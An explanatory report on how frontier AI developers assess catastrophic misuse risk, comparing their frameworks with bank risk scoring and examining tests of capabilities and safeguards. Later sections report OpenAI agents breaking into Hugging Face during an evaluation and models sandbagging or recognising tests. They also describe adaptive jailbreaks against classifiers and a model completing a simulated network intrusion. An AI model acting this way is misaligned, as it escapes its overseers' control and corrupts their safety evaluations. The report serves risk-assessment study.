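# Scoring the Risk of Catastrophic AI Misuse When Harms Are Heavy-Tailed

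## The method and its origin in enterprise risk management

Catastrophic misuse of AI means deliberately using an AI system to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, try to judge this risk before they release a model. They usually estimate how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, then how well the safeguards work, and infer from the two how much risk remains.

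Companies have long used much the same procedure to manage the risks of fraud, fire and bad loans, and banks use a closely related one against money laundering.

### What counts as catastrophic

Suppose four people, one with a degree in microbiology, want to release a pathogen in a crowded railway station. Without help, they would probably fail at some practical step, for example because a culture dies and none of them can tell why. With a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work about as well as an experienced scientist, they get past that step, carry out the attack, and kill three hundred people. The attackers used an ability the model had, and the model did not malfunction or escape anyone's control.

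California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, contains the full text, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the effective date as 1 January 2026. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than one billion dollars in property damage or losses. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an incident with ten deaths and forty-five serious injuries would qualify, and the attack on the station is well above the threshold.

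The act applies to three kinds of model conduct: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; and evading the control of the developer or user. The third kind need not involve a malicious person, so the act covers more than misuse. It also leaves out some misuse. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a break-in seems to fall outside the definition, whatever the damage, because a human is supervising. The act also excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), so a model's answer does not count if a textbook would have served the four attackers equally well.

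The act sets a minimum severity but no grades above it, so an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills five million both qualify. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, to publish how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they apply mitigations, and how they review whether those mitigations are adequate when deciding to deploy. These requirements roughly follow the outline of the three-step procedure, but the act leaves the calculations to the companies.

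### The terms, and one small sum

Likelihood is the chance that something happens. In *Risk management* (2018), the standard numbered ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) deliberately defines the term broadly, so that it covers both a measured frequency and an expert's verbal guess. Severity, which ISO calls "consequence", is how bad the result is if the thing does happen. Risk combines the two, though ISO's definition, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", is broad enough to include good surprises. A narrower definition is more useful for safety work. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the one in a companion guide for safety standards, where risk means the probability and severity of harm to people.

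Expected harm combines likelihood and severity into one number. You multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance this year of an attack that kills 300 people, and otherwise nothing happens, the expected harm for the year is three deaths, although the actual number will be either zero or 300.

Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose if no controls were in place. A control is any measure that makes misuse less likely or less harmful, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or checking who its users are. Developers also call controls safeguards or mitigations. Control effectiveness is the share of the inherent risk that a control removes in actual operation. The definition specifies actual operation because, as ISO cautions in its own definition, controls "may not always exert the intended or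 assumed modifying effect". Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the controls.

Now the sum, with invented figures. Suppose that ten serious attempts at catastrophic misuse would take place each year, each of which would succeed if nothing stopped it. That is the inherent risk, expressed as a count. Suppose the controls stop 90 percent of them. Then

residual risk = 10 × (1 − 0.90) = 1 successful attempt a year.

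If each success would kill 60 people, expected harm falls from 600 deaths a year to 60.

The result is quite sensitive to the estimated share of attempts that the controls stop. If they stop 80 percent rather than 90, two attempts get through each year and the residual risk doubles. If they stop 99 percent, one gets through every ten years. The calculation also assumes that all ten attempts would do equal harm, so that stopping nine of them removes nine tenths of it. That assumption may be close enough for card fraud, but it is much less safe for attacks with pathogens.

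### From company risk registers to banks

Enterprise risk management puts all of a company's risks, from lawsuits to floods, through one process. Under ISO 31000, one of its two best-known reference texts, an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, evaluates them against criteria it has chosen, then treats the ones that need it. The other text comes from COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations. Under its 2004 framework, managers assess each risk twice, as inherent risk before they respond to it and as residual risk afterwards.

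Both texts are general. The version closest to what AI developers now do comes from banks' work against money laundering, and the two share more than vocabulary. Unlike a borrower who defaults, who has often just had bad luck, a launderer is an adversary who hides among many honest customers, uses the product much as they do, and changes his methods when the bank catches on. Someone misusing a chatbot is in a similar position.

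US bank examiners judge a bank's risk assessment against *BSA/AML Risk Assessment*, a chapter in the manual of FFIEC, the US council of banking regulators. (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, and AML is anti-money-laundering.) The bank first lists its risk categories, typically products, services, customers and geographic locations. It then analyses them in detail, using transaction data where possible. FFIEC shows why the second step is needed with an example of two banks that each send 100 international transfers a day. At the first, about 90 percent are recurring, well-documented payments for long-standing customers. At the second, 90 percent are one-off payments or are for people who are not customers. The two banks may well face different risks even though they send the same number of transfers. After this analysis, the bank designs controls to fit the risks it found.

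FFIEC prescribes no format and does not use the terms "inherent risk" or "residual risk", but the banking industry does. Community Banking Connections' *Assessing Inherent BSA/AML Risk at Community Banks* makes identifying the inherent risk of products, customers and places the first step of a compliance programme. The Wolfsberg Group's *Risk Assessment FAQs* sets out the whole sequence, including sample scores. When the FAQs were published, Regulation Tomorrow (2015), a blog on financial regulation, described the group as an association of thirteen global banks.

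Wolfsberg Group divides the risk assessment into three phases. In the first, the bank scores inherent risk under five headings: clients, products and services, delivery channels, geographies, and other factors such as rapid growth or staff turnover. In the sample ratings, an ordinary retail customer is low risk, while a wealthy individual and a company whose shares belong to whoever physically holds the certificates are both high risk. An account rates as riskier if the customer opened it unsolicited than if the bank sought the customer out. The bank then assigns each heading a weight. In the sample weights, clients make up 25 to 35 percent of the total and channels 5 to 10 percent.

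For example, a private bank might weight clients at 30 percent, products at 30, countries at 20, channels at 10 and the remainder at 10, and score low risk as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3. If it rates clients and products high, countries and channels moderate, and the rest low, its inherent risk score is 2.5 out of 3.

In the second phase, the bank rates each control on whether its design is sound and whether it operates as designed. Transaction monitoring and checks on who the client is carry the most weight in the samples, at 20 to 30 percent each, compared with 5 to 10 percent for record keeping. The Wolfsberg Group does not allow a plan to fix a weak control to lower the residual risk. The bank gets credit at the next assessment if the fix has worked.

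In the third phase the bank combines the inherent risk and control ratings into a residual risk rating, and the guidance is inconsistent about how to do this. One suggested rule is that a business with high inherent risk can never have low residual risk, however good its controls. Yet in the sample table the inherent rating makes no difference. Any business whose controls score 90 percent or more gets low residual risk, while a business with low inherent risk and controls at 75 percent gets high residual risk, which is more than it started with. The Wolfsberg Group offers the table only as an illustration and expects banks to document their own methods, so it would be unfair to criticize it too heavily. Still, thirteen large banks published it as an example of good practice, which suggests that combining the two ratings is harder than it looks.

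### The same steps at Google DeepMind

The clearest case of an AI developer using this scheme is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which the company published on 17 April 2026. Its risk management process has five steps, in this order:

1. **Risk identification.** The company works out which severe harms its models might contribute to and writes specific scenarios for them. For misuse the domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
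2. **Inherent risk assessment.** It tests what the model could contribute to those scenarios without appropriate mitigations, by comparing its abilities with capability thresholds fixed in advance.
3. **Risk mitigation.** It applies security measures against theft of the model, and deployment measures such as safety training and monitoring against misuse by people with access.
4. **Residual risk assessment.** It evaluates how effective those measures are, and where they fall short, through penetration tests, threat modelling and other trials.
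5. **Risk acceptance determination.** It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Steps two to four of the framework match the bank's three phases, and two have the same names. The framework cites other AI safety documents and the research organisation RAND's work on security but no banking guidance, so the influence of banking shows in the terms and their order. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, lists the five-step structure among the changes in this version, but notes that many of the elements existed before.

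A bank scores a business line, with its particular customers and countries, whereas Google DeepMind starts from the model and what it can do. A model that reaches no threshold at step two counts as acceptable with no further assessment of residual risk. Google DeepMind also has no equivalent of the bank's weights and percentages. Its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", with a world without generative AI as the baseline, but the company attaches no figure to "severe". The GovAI commentary complains that Google DeepMind never explains how a severe weapons risk differs in practice from a "significant" one, which triggers a lighter process. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

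Ziosi and colleagues are more sceptical about the field as a whole. They go through each stage of ISO 31000 and argue that emerging safety practice for frontier AI often departs from established risk management, and may even undermine it. On their view, a developer can use the names of the stages without following the rigorous practices that made them useful in other fields.

### What the banks have to check against

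Much of that discipline comes from past losses. A bank that rates one loan portfolio as riskier than another will find out within a few years whether it was right, because many borrowers default and the bank records each default. If the portfolio it rated safer loses more money, the bank corrects the scores.

This is of limited help with money laundering. The Wolfsberg Group says banks can easily quantify credit and market risk but calls financial-crime assessments subjective, and successful laundering mostly goes unseen. Still, a bank can check its scores every year against some outside evidence, including millions of transactions, a steady flow of suspicious-activity reports, audit findings, and the fines regulators impose on its competitors.

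An AI developer has evidence of this sort only about minor misuse, such as counts of attempts to get around a model's refusals or of accounts closed for abuse. Google DeepMind lists the historical incidence and severity of related events among the factors in its residual risk assessment. For catastrophic misuse there is almost nothing to count, since no publicly known case of AI misuse has killed people on the scale that California's act describes. The lack of such cases is weak evidence about the risk. If the true chance of such an event were one in twenty each year, the probability of three years without one would still be about 86 percent. At one in two thousand it would be only somewhat higher, so three years without an event barely help distinguish the two rates.

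More years would help if the harms were all roughly similar in size. But there is reason to suspect that the distribution of harm has a heavy tail, meaning that very large harms are rare but still common enough to matter to the average. Such losses can look mild for decades until one event outweighs all the earlier ones combined. If misuse follows this pattern, the ten attempts in the calculation above differ greatly in the harm they would cause, and controls that stop nine of them may leave most of the expected harm in place.

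## How developers assess inherent misuse risk

Developers estimate inherent risk mainly from what a model can do, because there are almost no past attacks to count. They imagine a particular attack, work out where the attackers would fail without help, and test whether the model would get them past that point.

### From a scenario to a test

Testers can use a scenario in which four people plan to release a pathogen in a railway station, because it specifies the weapon, the group's skill, and the step where the plan fails. "Terrorism" alone is too broad to test. Google DeepMind starts from the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to make one of those paths work.

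Some paths never reach the testing stage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely:

- Someone can trace a plausible causal path from the model to the harm.
- Tests can measure the ability in question.
- The harm is severe.
- People could not already cause it with older tools, such as those available in 2021.
- The harm either strikes at once or is impossible to undo in practice.

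OpenAI judges that biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks meet all five criteria. It puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower category for further research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, suggests why. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and equipment, and much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. A developer can therefore leave a very severe scenario out of its regular tests partly because it has no way to test for it.

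The developer also has to decide who the attacker is, since an answer that is useless to a professor may be decisive for a beginner. In OpenAI's main biological scenario, the attacker is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the microbiology graduate in the station group would count. In Google DeepMind's weapons scenarios, the attackers have low to medium resources.

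OpenAI uses two definitions of large-scale harm. Under the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework uses figures close to the much lower ones in California's act. An attack that killed three hundred people would qualify under the governance framework but fall well short under the Preparedness Framework.

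Next comes the step the group cannot manage alone, which in the station case was working out why a culture died. The difference between harmless and dangerous help can be quite small here. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for weapons risk. A tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine, or gives minor help to experts, yet it can troubleshoot common laboratory failures and give step-by-step instructions with specific parameters. A tier 2 model gives a beginner advice similar to a conversation with a specialist. If the culture died for a common reason, a model in either tier might identify it. The tiers differ only when the cause is something a non-specialist would struggle to find online.

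OpenAI first checks whether a model supplies the missing step by running automated tests on tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. Failing some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not prove that it has. The company therefore also uses evidence from outside testers and from red-teaming, in which human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Google DeepMind gives its models extra software tools and computing time during testing to approximate what people will build with them after release.

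Because models keep improving between tests, Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" ahead of each critical level, which should warn the company that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If they find it is still far away, they may move the alert threshold. The company carries out the full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if their new abilities could undermine the reasoning in the earlier assessment.

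### The thresholds side by side

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger controls. Google DeepMind has critical levels for severe harm and, for weapons, a lower "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI's thresholds are High and Critical. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the scenario behind each. The table leaves out Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory.

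| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, tracked, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | A material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, critical, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Google DeepMind, critical, cyber | Not specified | High-impact cyberattacks that add expected harm at severe scale |
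| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Novices | Creating known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the full engineering of a biological one |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Not specified | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of practical flaws |
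| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a goal | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Access to non-novel chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert backing | New weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |

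OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk levels for biological weapons roughly correspond. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern people of modest means who want a weapon that already exists, while Critical and CB-2 concern more capable people who want a new one. There is no such match for cyberattacks, because Anthropic's risk report has no separate category for cyber misuse. Its four categories of catastrophe are two for weapons, one for sabotage by AI models and one for automated research.

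Google DeepMind measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures a novice's gain against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Both baselines stay fixed as AI improves, so a new model that can help someone rescue a dying laboratory culture still gives uplift (extra ability compared with the baseline) even if every rival's model can already do the same. Google DeepMind considers rival models only later, when it judges the residual risk.

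A model at OpenAI's High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and the 2025 framework says OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, notes that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level and gave no details of its capability tests.

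OpenAI has since committed to changing the framework so that it better reflects future models and the environments they operate in, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). No rewritten version seems to have appeared by late November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new requirements such as safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes industry-wide thresholds that use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. That proposal is mostly about keeping control of systems much smarter than people, and a general measure like perplexity would not show whether a model can help with a pathogen in particular.

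Google DeepMind's levels were still in use in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately assesses the company's new model against the critical and tracked levels for weapons.

### How OpenAI placed a model at Critical

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has put at its Critical level for cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued testing.

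By 1 September OpenAI had reached a firmer view, which *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write programs that exploit publicly known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this set than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and exploited two zero-days (flaws that nobody had reported).

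Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of ability, but deciding whether it meets the threshold still takes judgment. The threshold requires zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert assessments that OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI inferred that the model could break other systems too, which is reasonable because a model that can break those two probably can. But the threshold does not say how many systems count as "many", and a stricter reader could have asked for more evidence.

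OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Whether this halt meets the 2025 wording is also open to interpretation, because it depends on whether the controls introduced during those weeks count as a specified standard. The release followed on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) from that day repeats the Critical rating.

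### What a yes or no leaves out

Developers who use capability thresholds check whether a model has certain abilities instead of estimating the likelihood and severity of harm. Google DeepMind accepts a model that reaches none of its capability thresholds without estimating how much harm it might still do, reasoning that it "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to serious scenarios.

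Suppose, for illustration, that a model just short of the threshold gets one in fifty would-be attackers past the missing step. If ten people try, probably none of them benefits, but if a thousand try, about twenty do. The ability test gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't measure how many people might misuse the model. It also doesn't measure how much harm each success would cause beyond the minimum that the scenario assumes.

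The first version of OpenAI's framework had Low and Medium levels as well as High and Critical. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes the removal of the lower two as a loss, because four levels made it possible to place a model on a rough scale from no danger to extreme danger. It also accepts the case for dropping them, since every decent model was already at least Medium and everyone had agreed that Medium models could be released. The lower levels therefore didn't change decisions and were mostly useful to outsiders who wanted to follow a trend.

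Developers use risk assessments as well as thresholds. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons and cyberattacks, although the tiers it publishes for this describe abilities. Anthropic publishes a verbal risk rating for each threat. In February 2026, it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new biological or chemical weapons, nor give novices enough help to develop them. It still rated the risk from new weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It rated the risk from existing weapons, for which it already applied its enhanced protections to the model, as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic thus gave the higher rating to the threat it thought the model could not yet assist. This ordering makes sense if the possible harm is enormous and the ability is hard to measure, but a threshold alone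 could not have expressed it.

There is still a good argument for thresholds. Nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack with a model's help, and a developer that had to estimate the number could choose one that let it release on schedule. A threshold written in advance is harder to manipulate. It also directs effort to something testers can examine before release, whereas the number of attackers becomes known only afterwards, if at all.

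### Testing novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model, withhold it from others, and compare their results. Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone, on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. In the group with models, 5.2 percent completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

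Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one person's success or failure noticeably changes the result. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with the models to six points better. The trial is compatible both with no effect and with models nearly doubling a novice's chance of finishing. There was weak evidence that models helped with single tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

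For the station attack, the trial is evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about a group that includes a trained microbiologist, has months to spare and can start again after each failure. It also did not test obtaining or releasing a pathogen, where real attackers may also fail. The models it used are now more than a year old, and a similar trial with late-2026 models could give quite different results, in either direction if the sample were this small.

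An average may be the wrong measure. Models could enable catastrophic misuse by helping a few unusually able and persistent people, even if they don't help the typical novice. A trial of 153 novices will contain very few such people.

### Testing models on a simulated network

Cyberattacks are easier to test because the model can carry out the attack on test computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, runs a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

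A 30 percent success rate per attempt can understate the risk when software can easily try again. If attempts were independent and failures had no consequences, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 97 percent. In a biological attack, by contrast, each failure uses up materials and weeks of work, and raises the chance of getting caught.

Real companies also notice failed attempts, which is the main difference between the range and an actual attack. The simulated network has no defenders who respond to the intruder, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that a model can link many separate steps into one attack on a weakly defended network, but not how it would do against a bank with a security team on duty. The range also doesn't measure damage. Full control of a small firm's network and full control of a hospital group's would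 both count as 32 steps, even though the consequences would be very different.

### What a determined user might still get

A developer has only weeks to test a model, but outsiders can keep experimenting for as long as it is available. Some of them will find better prompts, build better tools around the model or spend more on computing. The developer's tests may therefore understate what a determined user can obtain.

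In its governance framework, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities and adds safety margins. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing them, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative.

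These replies are right in principle, but neither framework quantifies the margin, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is wide enough. OpenAI has underestimated a model at least once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Nobody was misusing the model, but a developer that underestimates a model in its own tests can also underestimate what an attacker would get from it.

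A model that can tell it is being tested may also hold back and perform worse than it would in real use. OpenAI calls this sandbagging, and plans either to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper bound. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon discusses the problem in its weapons assessment. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, finds that the model recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. He also notes that Google could not rule out that the model had crossed several thresholds. If that becomes the usual finding, a crossed threshold will increasingly reflect the limits of the tests and be less useful for comparing how dangerous models are.

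### Scenarios nobody wrote down

Every stage of the assessment depends on the developer's list of scenarios. A model gets no score for a route to harm that is missing from the list, and better testing doesn't help with an attack the developer never imagined. OpenAI narrows its list further by requiring that a risk be measurable.

Developers say they keep revising the list of risks they assess. Google DeepMind looks for new risk domains as part of its research, reviews its framework at least once a year, and uses what it learns from incidents after release. It also evaluates general abilities such as reasoning and tool use, which would matter in many attacks, including unforeseen ones. OpenAI puts risks that it cannot yet measure well into research categories and may add them to its main list later.

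Revising a risk assessment works best when a new kind of misuse first appears in small cases. Fraud with cloned voices, for example, can start with a few victims, which leaves time to react. A new biological weapon might give no such warning, and the first case the developer learns of would then be a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in was a milder surprise of this kind. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and their main training runs, which it considered the most dangerous activities, but the break-in came from an evaluation.

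## How the effectiveness of controls is measured

Once a developer has determined that a model exceeds a capability threshold, it has to estimate how much of the risk its controls remove. Distinguishing controls that remove 90 percent of the risk from controls that remove 99 percent takes a great deal of testing, and it may be impossible when the people trying to get around the controls learn from their failures.

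### What each control acts on

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding when AI systems are fit to deploy, writes the expected harm from misuse as a product of three factors:

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds despite the controls × average severity of a success

When there are several attempts a year, the number of attempts replaces the probability of an attempt. Most controls mainly lower one of these factors. The last row of the table concerns the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

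| Control | What it does | Factor it mainly lowers | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Success | Share of harmful requests the model refuses, whether people ask plainly or try to trick it |
| Classifiers | Separate software reads prompts and answers, and blocks some of them | Success | Share of harmful exchanges it catches, share of harmless ones it blocks, hours an expert needs to defeat it |
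| Monitoring and account bans | Software and staff search usage for signs of misuse and close accounts | Success of long projects, and repeat attempts | Share of planted cases they find, time until they close the account |
| Identity checks | Establish who users are before they get fuller access | Attempts | Share of false applicants who get through |
| Security of the weights | Keeps outsiders from copying the model | Attempts with an unprotected copy | Whether hired intruders can reach the weights |

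If identity checks halve the number of attempts, and refusals and classifiers together cut the chance of success by 90 percent, 5 percent of the inherent risk remains. This holds only if the people who still try are no more capable than the ones who gave up.

A single failure of weight security can undo most of the other controls, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers, the monitoring or the identity checks.

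Almost nothing in the table lowers severity. Monitoring may interrupt a cyberattack halfway and limit the damage. But once the group planning the station attack has the laboratory advice it lacked, closing its account won't make the outbreak smaller. Most measures that would do so are outside the developer's product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says its members can, among other things, support pathogen surveillance and protective equipment.

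Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Filtering reduces what the model can do before any other control applies, so a developer should count it either as lower inherent risk or as a control, but not both. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on filtering alone, because a model can sometimes piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources and heavy filtering would also hinder legitimate medical and security work. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that filtering worked well in openly available protein models, but that further training by users might undo it.

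The share of misuse that classifiers and monitoring catch means little without the number of false alarms. Suppose people hold ten million conversations a day with a model, and ten of these are serious attempts at misuse. If a classifier catches nine of the ten but also flags one in a thousand harmless conversations, staff must sort through about 10,000 false alarms a day to find nine real cases. The developer can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more misuse. Human reviewers may judge the ambiguous cases better, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but they are slow.

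### Design and operation

Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness separately, whereas a single percentage combines them. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if it ran as intended. Operating effectiveness is whether it runs everywhere it should throughout the period under review. Banks that follow the Wolfsberg Group's guidance rate their controls on both.

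OpenAI's experience in July 2026 suggests that well-designed safeguards can fail for lack of coverage. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI is right, the safeguards were good enough but failed to protect because nobody had switched them on for the model responsible. Coverage can also fail on a single route to a model, as it did at Anthropic with a platform for contractors.

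Srivastava proposes four cumulative levels of assurance for a control:

- **Level 0:** the control exists and someone has recorded it.
- **Level 1:** someone has reviewed its design, including whether the model could get around it.
- **Level 2:** testers have measured it under realistic challenge, and it met a threshold they fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** an independent party has verified those measurements.

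A team that tests its own control can reach level 2 at most. A control that misses its threshold stays at level 1, however carefully the team measured it. For severe or irreversible harms, Srivastava requires level 2 and expects level 3. The level 1 review also covers whether something outside the model's own judgment enforces the control. On a strict reading, refusal training could never pass, since a refusal is the model's own judgment. The scheme is one researcher's proposal and nobody has validated it empirically, but it is useful for assessing developers' claims. A published list of safeguards, for example, establishes only level 0.

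AISI set out its own procedure in February 2025 in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer starts by stating what its safeguards must achieve and against whom. For example, if its rules forbid customers to use the model for cyberattacks, the matching requirement is that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. Testers can try to show that the safeguards don't meet this requirement. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan justify its claim. AISI wants third parties either to collect the evidence or to check it.

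This procedure lists safeguards that act on people who already have access, safeguards that keep people out, and "maintenance" safeguards that keep the others working over time. The maintenance group is the procedure's closest equivalent to operating effectiveness. The procedure does not cover theft of the weights, so a developer that follows it still needs separate evidence on security.

Test results also go out of date. Srivastava proposes attaching to each result the exact configuration tested and an expiry date, so that a major change to the model invalidates any result that depends critically on it. Some developers use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal calculations, which the Frontier Model Forum says generally need retraining for each new model version. In its report on the enhanced protections it calls ASL-3, Anthropic cautions that the effectiveness of its safeguards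 "may shift dynamically". It also presents the large red-teaming exercise on earlier versions of its classifiers separately from the tests of the version it was about to release.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers try 300 times to get past a control and fail every time. The control may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

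(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a control has no failures in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, testers can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Srivastava gives the exact number of clean trials needed for each bound: 29 for 10 percent, 299 for 1 percent, and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. A bound of one failure in a million would need about three million clean trials. A single failure among 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent.

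This is only a bound on how often the control fails. Estimating the share of the risk it removes requires comparing results with and without the control. Srivastava works through a hypothetical case in which harm follows in 12 of 40 trials without the control (30 percent) and 1 of 80 with it (1.25 percent), so the control seems to remove 96 percent of the harm. But both samples are small. If the true rate with the control is at the top of its uncertainty range and the true rate without it is at the bottom of its range, 41 percent of the harm remains. Srivastava therefore recommends reporting the conservative figure, a 59 percent reduction.

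### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble the attempts the control will face in use, but neither assumption holds when an attacker learns from earlier attempts.

Suppose a classifier fails on one phrasing in 10,000. Testers who draw 300 phrasings at random have a 97 percent chance of seeing no failure. An attacker instead searches for a phrasing that works, learning from each rejection, then uses it every time and may publish it. For everyone who knows that phrasing, the failure rate is close to 100 percent, even though the test result was accurate for random phrasings. Srivastava adds that the number of attempts changes with the system and its controls, so a result holds only for the version tested and the amount of effort the testers put in.

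Repeated attempts also raise a user's chance of success. OpenAI ran its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to answer requests that its developer forbids. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it let through about a fifth as many. Still, if each try were independent, a user who sent eight such requests would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. Banning the account after the third try would cut that chance to 23 percent. The calculation ignores OpenAI's classifiers, which may block an answer even when the model gives one.

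One answer from a model is rarely enough for a weapons project, which may need dozens. Someone who had to find a new way past the model's refusals each time would almost certainly fail at some point. Testers therefore look above all for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of malicious requests and let a user ask as many questions as the project needs.

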